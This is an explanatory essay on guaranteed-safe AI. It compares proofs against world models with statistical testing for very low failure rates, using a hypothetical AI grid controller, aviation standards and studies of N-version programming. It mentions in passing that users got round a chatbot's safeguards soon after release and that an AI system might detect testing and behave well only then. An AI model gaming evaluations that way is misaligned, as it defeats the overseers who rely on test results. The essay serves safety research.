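# Does Verifying an AI System Against a World Model Avoid the Limits of Testing for Very Low Failure Rates?

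## Guaranteed-safe AI and the demand for very low failure rates

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for establishing the safety of AI systems by mathematical proof. The proof is about a model of the world in which the system acts, and it quantifies how likely the system is to cause an outcome that people have ruled out in advance. Proponents intend it for systems whose failure would be so harmful that ordinary testing cannot give enough confidence in their safety. Much of the dispute is about what it would take to trust the model.

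An electricity grid is a good test case. Supply must match demand from second to second, and when it does not, protective equipment disconnects lines and generators, sometimes in a cascade that blacks out a whole region. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) describes AI as increasingly vital to the American grid and as a source of new security and safety concerns. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

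Suppose a grid company wants to give an AI controller full control of balancing, and will tolerate a regional collapse caused by the controller no more than once in ten thousand years. That is about one collapse in ninety million hours, or roughly 10^-8 per hour. The company cannot run a trial that long. It could instead write a mathematical model of the grid and prove that the controller stays within the limit in that model. It would then need to know whether the real grid behaves like the model.

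### Failure rates

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time. At a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is approximately λt when λt is small. Failure rates are a natural way to describe turbine blades, which wear out, but software doesn't wear out. A program has its faults from the day it ships, and it normally does the same thing every time it has the same input and internal state.

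*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, attributes the randomness of software failures to unpredictable inputs from the program's surroundings, which occasionally trigger a fault. If each input does so with probability p, and the program handles K inputs an hour, failures occur at a rate of about Kp per hour. Suppose a controller reads its sensors ten times a second and must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours. Its probability of mishandling any given input must then be less than 2.78 × 10^-15.

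The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its surroundings. The same controller could be extremely reliable on a grid powered by coal plants but quite unreliable on one with many rooftop solar panels.

Butler and Finelli class failure rates below 10^-7 per hour as ultra-reliability, rates from 10^-7 to 10^-3 as moderate reliability, and higher rates as low reliability. The hypothetical grid controller falls in the ultra-reliability range, where they calculate that testing a single unit can take more than a million years.

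### Where 10^-9 comes from

Aviation's best-known target, 10^-9 per flight hour, goes back to Concorde. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American regulator's guidance on aircraft systems, gives the history. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that a tenth of them came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. It reasoned that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours, or 10^-7 per hour. Analysing every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of the allowance, 10^-9 per hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values.

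Lesser failures get looser limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, discomfort | about 10^-3 or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10^-9 or less |

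The strictest limit makes more sense when considered for a whole fleet rather than one aircraft. A thousand airliners flying 60,000 hours each accumulate 60 million hours. At 10^-9 per hour, a particular catastrophic failure has about a 6 percent chance of occurring on any of them. At 10^-7 per hour, it would occur about six times.

Besides setting the 10^-9 figure, the FAA requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, and it does not accept a calculated 10^-9 as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Manufacturers compute the figure from the failure rates of components and an analysis of which combinations would be fatal, rather than by waiting for failures. Aviation's strictest guarantees therefore already rely partly on models, and the FAA expects manufacturers to justify their assumptions, data and methods. For complex systems, it accepts that exhaustive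 testing may be impossible and also considers the rigour of the development process.

There is no special reason to apply the number itself to AI, since it depends on a 1960s accident rate and an assumed count of one hundred failure conditions. The reasoning behind it carries over better. If a society fixes the expected harm it will accept per year, an event ten times as bad has to be ten times as rare. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which gave the approach its name, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) think it plausible that some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft and nuclear plants, and conclude that the standards for them should be at least as strict. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws a similar comparison with jet engines and nuclear reactors, but adds that current methods cannot give strong assurances of this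 kind about frontier systems, the most capable AI models.

### Proof in place of trials

Formal verification means proving, in steps that a machine can check, that a program or design meets a precisely stated requirement. In a toy example, a controller decides once a minute whether to discharge a battery that supports the grid. If the charge is at 5 percent or more, the controller may discharge the battery, which lowers the charge by at most 3 percentage points a minute. Otherwise it leaves the battery idle. The requirement is that the charge never falls below 2 percent.

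Suppose the charge is now at least 2 percent. If it is at least 5 percent, a minute of discharging leaves at least 2 percent. If it is between 2 and 5 percent, the battery sits idle and the charge does not change. Either way, the charge is still at least 2 percent a minute later, and the same argument applies to every later minute. A battery that starts out charged therefore never breaks the requirement, whatever the pattern of demand, and this short proof covers more histories than any test programme could run.

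For real software, such proofs are hard to find. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of seL4, a small operating system kernel that took "gargantuan effort" to build and verify. Checking a finished proof is much easier, and one checker for the Metamath proof language is just 300 lines of Python. This difference is attractive for AI safety because a powerful but untrusted system can search for the proof, and people need to trust only the small program that checks it.

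However, the checker cannot establish that the premises are true. The battery proof assumed that an idle battery keeps its charge, but real batteries slowly discharge. If this one were left idle at 2 percent, its charge would fall below the limit, even though the proof that it could not is valid.

### The three components

Guaranteed-safe AI extends formal verification from a program's computations to their effects in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues describe three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs may affect the world. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable, and with what probability. The verifier proves or bounds how far the system satisfies the specification within the world model.

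For the grid, the world model would describe lines, generators, swings in demand, equipment faults, and how all of these respond to the controller's commands. The specification might require the chance of a regional collapse to be below 10^-8 per hour, and the verifier would have to derive that bound for the actual controller. Without a world model, the verifier could only establish facts about the controller's inputs and outputs, such as that it never issues two contradictory commands, and could not establish whether the grid would keep supplying power.

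Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one whose specification, verifier and world model together produce a quantitative safety guarantee. Their definition requires the specification to encode the risks that society is prepared to run, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must supply a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model. This guarantee may be a proof certificate or a bound on a probability, but the definition also allows weaker assurances, such as an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation grows without limit. The world model should cover all possible future effects of the system and its environment relevant to the specification, and "if feasible" it should conservatively over-approximate them.

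That last condition matters most. A sound over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, so a proof about the model also holds for the system. For the battery, such a model would allow an idle minute to use anything from zero to, say, 0.1 percentage points of charge. The old proof then fails, as it should, and the designer learns that the controller has to recharge the battery when it runs low.

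This is easy enough when there is one number to track, but on a power grid "all potential future effects" include storms, software updates, electricity traders and saboteurs. The definition requires a conservative bound only "if feasible", which allows for cases where modellers cannot produce one. It does not specify how far a guarantee can be relied on in those cases.

People have to understand the world model, but the definition does not require them to understand how the AI system works internally. The controller can be an inscrutable neural network, as long as the verifier can establish that the network, or each of its outputs, satisfies the specification.

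### The objection to relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same kind of driving. But other motorists may get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, and road conditions would then differ from those in the test.

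They argue that any empirical evaluation assumes that the test inputs sufficiently resemble the inputs the system will receive in use, and they see several reasons to doubt this for advanced AI. Conditions drift over long periods, and powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. Adversaries search for inputs that no tester tried. OpenAI evaluated its ChatGPT model for months, and users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. A system might even detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple (2024) similarly objects in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme, that testers examine a finite set of questions while users can ask anything. He calls for guarantees that hold across an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, and proofs can give guarantees of that form.

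All this is a good reason not to assume that test results will carry over to deployment. But it doesn't follow that world models will carry over any better, since modellers also learn about the grid from its past. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on some beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is useful because outsiders can then challenge those beliefs, though an explicit assumption can still be false.

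They also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought failures below 0.4 percent per decade. That is about 5 × 10^-8 per hour, which is within the ultra-reliable range. This precedent is encouraging for theory, but engineers had many bridges and many decades to find out whether the theory was right.

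### Origins of the proposal

The division of labour owes something to Eric Drexler's "open agency" model. Instead of a single opaque agent that makes plans and acts on them, he proposed that some systems generate plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in limited steps. David Dalrymple (davidad) added a demand for proofs, which Drexler had not made, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He also kept learning a world model separate from planning and acting. His draft listed the hypotheses the scheme depended on, including that people could train a model accurate enough for the purpose and still understand it as well as they understand existing science. He considered this plausible but speculative.

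In September 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro argued for relying on proof because a clever adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs, but no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. However, one of the open problems they list is bounding the errors that arise when engineers approximate a physical device as a computation. Until someone does that, a proof that something is impossible applies only to the approximation of the device.

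At Britain's Bletchley Summit on AI safety, Dalrymple, Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell recognised how similar their agendas were. Their joint paper, with seventeen authors, followed in 2024. By then Dalrymple was directing the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, and one of the programme's candidate demonstrations was grid balancing. His thesis for the programme requires teams of people to audit the mathematical models, because the models are the "root of trust" for everything certified against them. A later paper, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and use it to build a symbolic abstraction for verification. It also points to recent methods that measure the error in such abstractions.

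### Does the burden shrink or move?

The grid company's limit is 10^-8 failures per hour. If the verifier proves that the controller never causes a collapse in the model, a real collapse can result only from model error, meaning real behaviour that the model excludes or assigns too low a probability. The controller's true failure rate is then at most the rate of such errors, so to claim 10^-8, the company needs grounds to believe that dangerous model errors occur less than once in a hundred million hours. If the proof leaves some risk within the model, that risk adds to the risk from model error, so dangerous model errors must be even rarer.

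The company may only have replaced a claim about the controller over a hundred million hours with a similar claim about its model of the grid. Or it may now have less to prove, because a model of a grid can draw on physics, on equipment that engineers have measured for decades and on deliberately pessimistic bounds, and can be reused for the next controller. The answer depends on whether the company can justify the required confidence in the model with less evidence and in less time than it would need to justify the same confidence in the controller by direct testing.

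## Why testing alone cannot show that failures are rare enough

To estimate how long the grid company would have to test the controller directly, suppose it runs n independent trials, each with the same probability p of failure. The chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would make this chance less than 5 percent, so the largest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3, this gives p ≈ 3/n.

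After n independent trials with no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. For a system that runs continuously, the 95 percent limit after t failure-free hours is about 3/t failures per hour. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole surgery. A surgeon who has done a hundred operations with no deaths can rule out a death rate above 3 percent, but not one of 2 percent.

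| Target failure probability | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence | Duration at one trial an hour, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4 months |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 340,000 years |

The grid company tolerates one collapse in ten thousand years, so its trial would have to run for thirty thousand years without one. A controller that only just met the target would have a 5 percent chance of passing. If the controller caused a single collapse during the trial, the 3 in the formula would rise to about 4.7, and the trial would have to run for another seventeen thousand years.

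Testing is practical for modest targets. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has software that shuts down the reactor when conditions become dangerous. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that the software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but the experts who assessed it thought the evidence supported only one failure in 1,000. A second look at the rest of the plant showed that one in 1,000 was good enough. Showing the original figure with 99 percent confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, and engineers later ran a test of that size, but the grid target is thousands of times stricter.

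### What counts as a trial

Besides a large n, the formula requires conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) list in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*: the probability of failure must stay constant, trials must be independent, testers must notice every failure, and the inputs in future use must have exactly the same distribution as the inputs in the trials. In one of their examples, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. No amount of failure-free testing with the signal present would have revealed this dependence.

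The 8,766 hours in a year of grid operation are not independent trials either, because neighbouring hours share the same weather, the same equipment and much the same demand, and a year contains only one winter.

Tests of AI systems raise the same difficulty. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines some of the zero or near-zero results published by developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks and allowed thirty attempts at each. The tests in Google's Gemini report allowed five to thirty attempts, depending on the difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly as n, and readers cannot assess a reported "0%" that comes with no count.

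The number of deployment attempts that test results can support also depends on what a system keeps from one attempt to the next. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task, and that fails all ten tests at each milestone. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent. At 97.5 percent confidence, the test results support at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

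Existing tests can be quite informative about common failures. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 harmless responses are enough to exclude a harm rate of 1 percent, and AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts. But 520 harmless responses can barely distinguish a harm rate of one in a thousand from half that rate, because a system with the higher rate is 77 percent as likely to produce them as a system with the lower rate.

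Kaur proposes using tests that better distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, rather than running more tests. Suppose an attack would succeed against a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and against a safe one 10 percent of the time. One failed attack would then provide as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts testing for a one-in-a-thousand harm. But this calculation requires testers to know both percentages, which is hard for a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen.

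Because developers can fix the failures they find, they need to know how likely the next session is to bring a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm that gives an upper limit on that probability. The limit stays valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing as soon as it is low enough. In its basic form, the algorithm requires the developer to draw test inputs independently from the same distribution as in deployment. The arithmetic above still applies. After n sessions without a failure, no method that relies only on the test record can give a 95 percent limit much below 3/n, because a system with that failure rate would produce the same record about one time in twenty.

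### How long a life test takes

Engineers often test products by running several units until some fail. Butler and Finelli calculated how long this would take for flight software. They assumed that the chance of mishandling an input stays constant, so that the time to failure follows an exponential distribution. They point out that if this chance changed over time, testers would have to estimate it separately for each stage of a mission, which would take even longer.

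Their requirement is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. That is 10^-10 per hour, ten times stricter than the FAA's figure for catastrophic failures. The mean time to failure is then about 10^10 hours. If testers run n units at once, replace any that fail and stop after r failures, the test takes on average 10^10 × r/n hours. Stopping at the first failure gives the shortest tests:

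| Units on test | Expected hours | Expected years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^10 | 1.14 million |
| 10 | 10^9 | 114,000 |
| 100 | 10^8 | 11,400 |
| 10,000 | 10^6 | 114 |

Butler and Finelli add that budgets for such expensive systems rarely stretch to more than ten units.

Even these durations are too short, because one failure is weak evidence about a rate. Suppose the testers want no more than a 5 percent risk of rejecting a system that meets the requirement. If they stop at the first failure, they will have a more than 50 percent chance of accepting a system that fails ten times as often as allowed. Waiting for three failures reduces that chance to about 1 percent, but takes 342 years with 10,000 units. The 3/n rule gives the same duration for 10,000 units, since it requires 3 × 10^10 failure-free hours in total.

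The grid company's requirement is a hundred times looser, but the company has only one grid to test on. It could install copies of the controller on other companies' grids, but those have different lines, power stations and weather. The hours of operation there would count only if these differences did not affect how often the controller fails, and the company would need some other way of knowing that.

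### Extrapolating from repaired faults

A program usually fails many times during development, and it improves as programmers find and repair the fault behind each failure. Statisticians fit formulas called reliability growth models to this improvement and extend them into the future, so that the earlier failures also contribute to the estimate.

Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from data in an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one of its programs, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. A straight line fits the logarithms of these probabilities reasonably well. If the line continued, the program would reach the required 2.78 × 10^-15 per input after 23 repairs.

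But the programmers have to find the 23rd fault before they can repair it. According to the line, this fault would show up about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. For the first program, using the growth model takes a third as long as waiting for a failure, and the testers must assume that a line they fitted to six points holds over a further eleven orders of magnitude.

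Real projects show similarly diminishing returns. In Littlewood's figures for a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing to 1,054 seconds after 74,364. It increased less than fourfold while total testing time increased nearly twelvefold. Programmers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In a large set of IBM problem reports that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in 5,000 years of running.

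A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood conservatively advises treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free operation since the last change. The testers then apply the 3/n rule again, with n starting from zero. A company that updates its controller every few months would never accumulate a large n.

### Voting among several versions

Engineers make very reliable hardware from less reliable parts by duplicating them. If three separate computers vote on every command, the system keeps working if any one of them fails. In the software equivalent, N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output.

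Butler and Finelli consider a system with three versions of a program, each of which runs once per second and fails on one run in a million. The system fails when at least two versions fail on the same run. If the versions fail independently, the probability that a given pair fails on the same run is 10^-12. There are three pairs, so the system fails on about 3 × 10^-12 of runs. Over the 3,600 runs in an hour, its probability of failure is about 1.08 × 10^-8, which is in the ultra-reliable range. Yet a few weeks of testing could be enough to show that each version fails on only one run in a million.

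If the versions tend to fail together, the system's failure rate can be far higher. Butler and Finelli put it anywhere from zero to about 10^-2 per hour. Their upper figure assumes that the system fails whenever any one version does. With majority voting, at least two versions must fail for the system to fail, which halves the worst case to about 5 × 10^-3 per hour. That is still half a million times the rate for independent versions.

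Testing cannot easily show whether different versions fail independently. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and that two fail together once in ten million hours. If they failed independently, joint failures would be hundreds of times rarer. Yet a hundred years of testing would have only about an 8 percent chance of revealing a joint failure, and testers who saw none might take that as proof of independence. A more complex model of joint failures would help only if someone could measure its parameters in a feasible time.

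Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the best-known experiment on this question. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

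Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 joint failures if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. The observed number was a hundred standard deviations higher.

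The shared mistakes were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programs from both universities failed on the same inputs, so attending the same university does not explain the shared failures. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one small program. They said that redundancy might still be useful, but that calculations assuming independence could overstate its benefit.

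Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents that used 23 models and three programming languages (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, there were 429 joint failures, when about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. Many versions made the same mistake of using the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the agent or the language did not eliminate the shared failures.

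Voting helped: the average version failed on 387 of the million inputs, while the average group of three failed on 131, and 68 percent of groups never failed. The worst version failed on 10,469 inputs, but no group failed on more than 419. Redundancy is worth having when agents can write extra versions so easily. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on less than one input, an improvement of more than a hundredfold instead of about threefold.

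### The odds of another failure-free run

The 3/n limit is the failure rate above which a clean record would be surprising, but it does not give the probability that the system will fail next year. To calculate that probability, a statistician needs a prior, a judgement of how plausible each failure rate was before the test. In 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined what follows when the prior is weak.

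In the simplest case, every failure rate λ gets equal weight. A system with rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). Integrating this over all rates from zero to infinity gives 1/t, and the same integral for 2t hours gives 1/(2t). The second is half the first, so a system that has run for t hours without failure, whether t is one hour or ten years' worth, has an even chance of running for another t hours without failure.

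More generally, the chance of surviving a further s hours is t/(t + s). To be 99 percent sure that the controller will run for another year without failing, the company would need to have already run it for 99 years without a failure. The equal-weight prior also gives a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below 3/t, the same limit as before.

The result depends on the prior, but switching to another weak prior does not change it much. A prior proportional to 1/√λ, which favours low failure rates, raises the chance of a second failure-free run of the same length from 50 to 71 percent. The required testing time is still of the same order as the period the claim covers. A strong prior can greatly reduce the testing required, but the company must then have good reasons for that prior.

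### Achieving and demonstrating reliability

A system can be more reliable than testing can show. The controller might have no dangerous faults, yet after a year of perfect operation its operators could rule out only failure rates above one in 2,900 hours. Littlewood draws the same distinction between achieving a level of reliability and demonstrating it before deployment. He notes that the service records of recent airliners had confirmed what engineers claimed in advance, but that equally competent engineers had been wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket.

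Butler and Finelli concluded that society must either accept much less demanding requirements for such software or stop trying to establish its reliability by experiment, and they found neither option appealing. They allowed an exception for systems that make decisions infrequently, because these need fewer trials and testers can run the trials faster than the decisions would occur in use. If each test takes a tenth of a second, reaching the expected first failure at their target rate takes 1.14 million years for a system that makes ten decisions a second, 32 years for one that makes a decision every hour, 16 months for one that decides daily, and 16 days for one that decides monthly.

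They thought this exception would rarely help with real-time control. Designers cannot slow down an autopilot to make it easier to test, and slower systems usually do more computation for each decision. Somebody also has to check whether each answer is right. But the exception is valuable for small programs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) reports an automated setup that ran and checked 320 tests a second on each processor core. With 32 cores, it could try every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags within a day. If the checker is right, no statistical inference is needed.

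Suppose the grid company used its AI system only to choose a schedule for the power stations once a day. A limit of 10^-8 collapses per hour is about 2.4 × 10^-7 per schedule, so the company would need about 12.5 million failure-free trials. A single computer running ten trials a second would finish in about two weeks. But each trial has to establish whether the schedule would have caused a collapse, which takes a whole day on a real grid. To find out in a tenth of a second, the company needs a simulation of the grid. That simulation is itself a world model, and the test result is only as good as its predictions of which schedules lead to collapse.

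## What a proof about a world model covers and what it leaves out

A simulation would let the grid company try millions of schedules, but each run follows only one possible history, while a proof about the same model covers every history the model allows. The proof guarantees only that if the world behaves as model M allows, the system will violate the specification with probability at most d.

M usually includes chance events, so one can think of it as a set of probability distributions over everything that might happen once the controller is running. The verifier shows that the probability of a violation is at most d under every distribution in the set. The company can apply this bound to the real grid if the distribution that actually governs the grid is in the set.

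Suppose M allows each of two transmission lines to fail on at most one day in a thousand and treats their failures as independent. Under M, both lines therefore fail on the same day at most once in a million days. If ice storms actually bring down both lines together once every ten years, double failures happen about 270 times as often as M allows, so the bound is false for the real grid even though its derivation from M is valid.

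Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how doubt about M weakens the guarantee. If M is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, and the controller provably satisfies the specification in M for n steps, then it satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million per hour, the company could be about 99.1 percent sure that the controller would meet the specification for a year, but it would still need a reason to believe that value of ε.

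A conditional is also true when nothing can satisfy its condition. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) gives an example from Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs. A programmer wants to assume that some natural number is below 10, but types "below 0". No such number exists, so the assumption is a contradiction, and Coq will accept a proof of anything from it. Similarly, every controller would pass verification against a grid model with contradictory constraints. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes an automatic search for such empty claims in software that others had already verified. The search helped uncover errors in the specifications, some of them years old.

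### What the proof replaces

If the verifier proves that the controller never violates the specification in M, nobody has to sample M's inputs or know how common each one is, and the proof holds even if an adversary chooses them. If it proves only that violations are rare, M still has to describe how often the dangerous inputs occur.

The proof also covers states that no test has reached. A grid with 300 lines can lose three at once in about 4.5 million ways. Hardly any of these will come up in a trial, but the proof covers each of them at every level of demand that M allows.

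A third saving comes when the company updates its controller. Littlewood advised restarting the count of failure-free hours after every repair. With verification, the company would still have to prove the new version safe, but it could reuse M. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to make safety cheaper over time, because developers have to pay for a rigorous suite of tests for every new system but can spread the cost of a good specification and a scalable verification method over many systems.

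However, a new controller may operate the grid in ways that the old one never did, such as switching thousands of batteries within a second, and engineers may never have checked M under those conditions. This is more likely if the controller was produced by optimisation. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that AI systems learn from data, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A search for controllers that do well in M will therefore tend to select ones that do well because of M's mistakes.

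### What the company still has to establish

The company has to trust its specification as well as M. If the specification only forbids a regional collapse, a controller that disconnects a city whenever demand rises could be proved to satisfy it. The company could add a rule against this, but it would also have to anticipate every other harmful way of preventing a collapse.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, for example to avoid collisions or to keep a machine within a safe region. Specifications for open-ended tasks are much harder to write. A specification that forbids a chatbot from giving harmful advice would need a formal definition of harm, and the world model would have to predict what people do with the advice. A simpler proxy may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises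 against the proxy.

The proof checker could be wrong too. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, but think it highly unlikely that anyone would exploit one by accident. That is reassuring when the proofs come from honest programmers, but less so in the guaranteed-safe AI proposals, where a powerful and untrusted system searches for anything the checker will accept. This is a good reason to keep the checker very small, as Tegmark and Omohundro suggest, and to run a second one written by different people.

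### Six levels of world model

How strict the condition is depends on what kind of model M is. Dalrymple and colleagues sort the options into six levels by how much safety each would provide if implemented successfully. The grid examples here are illustrations.

| Level | World model | Example for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data | A controller trained on old operating records |
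| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | A neural network that predicts the grid's next state from its current state and the controller's commands |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models by human scientists | A system that proposes many accounts of how blackouts spread, and rates the engineers' own accounts as plausible |
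| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations and failure rates for every line and generator, which engineers have checked one by one |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Generator equations derived from mechanics and electromagnetism, with proven limits on their error |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the controller never issues two contradictory commands |

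Level 1 models already exist in many forms. Wang and colleagues describe Genie, which learned from unlabelled video to generate scenes that users can act in, and OccWorld, which predicts which parts of the space around a car will be occupied. They warn that accurate predictions alone do not make such a model safe to rely on. In their example, a robot approaches an obstacle it can no longer see. If the robot's world model no longer includes the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, and the planner chooses that path. A proof that the robot never hits anything in the model would not prevent the collision.

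A language model might write the world model as a program with explicit probabilities. That world model would be at level 2 or 3, depending on how thoroughly people audited the program. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the amount of computation to be a main obstacle at level 4. Their ranking does not account for how likely each approach is to succeed.

A single system can also mix levels. They suggest that designers might hold sensors to level 5 but have to accept less rigour for social phenomena. If the grid's stability depends on both its sensors and its electricity traders, the overall guarantee is only as trustworthy as the model of the traders.

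Level 5 seems to avoid model error altogether, but it allows only specifications about what the controller itself determines, such as its commands. Even these specifications don't quite hold in all possible worlds, because they depend on a computer executing the program as written. A proof about software therefore rests on a model of the machine that runs it. Engineers have decades of experience with such models and their failures.

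### Code, machine and outcome

Proving a claim about a program is different from proving that people will be safe, though the two are easy to confuse. In the earlier battery example, the claim about the code is that the program orders the battery to idle whenever the reading is below 5 percent. The claim about the machine is that the real charge never falls below 2 percent. The claim about the outcome might be that a hospital relying on the battery never loses power.

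Even if the program is correct, the controller will drain the battery if the charge sensor is stuck at 60 percent. The charge can also stay above 2 percent throughout a three-day storm and still be far too little for the hospital.

For the 2021 landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that flaws in the onboard software would not cause a malfunction. The guarantee did not cover a defective transistor in the computer or the physical process of landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software and programming errors make up about a fifth of the risk. If verification had removed all of those errors but no other risks, about 40 percent of the missions would still have failed.

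The rover example is a famous success of formal verification, but the verification covered only the code, whereas guaranteed-safe AI is supposed to cover the machine and the outcome as well. The engineers never tried to prove that the rover would land safely, so the example doesn't show that such a proof is impossible.

A narrow specification can reduce the gap between these claims. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. With a fixed list of forbidden sequences, the proof mainly has to show that the software compares each order with the list correctly and that nobody can bypass the check. They also propose screening any sequence for its risk of harmful uses, which is far more ambitious because it requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Neither kind of screening would stop someone from ordering harmless fragments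 and assembling them elsewhere, unless the specification covered that too.

### Where verified software has failed

The record of verified software shows what a proof covers and leaves out when the world beyond it consists mainly of other programs and computer chips. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code written in C into processor instructions. It has a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the behaviour of the source code.

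Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert against its competitors. They generated random C programs, translated each one with several compilers and compared how the compiled programs behaved. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Unrelated compilers never produced the same wrong answer, unlike the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students.

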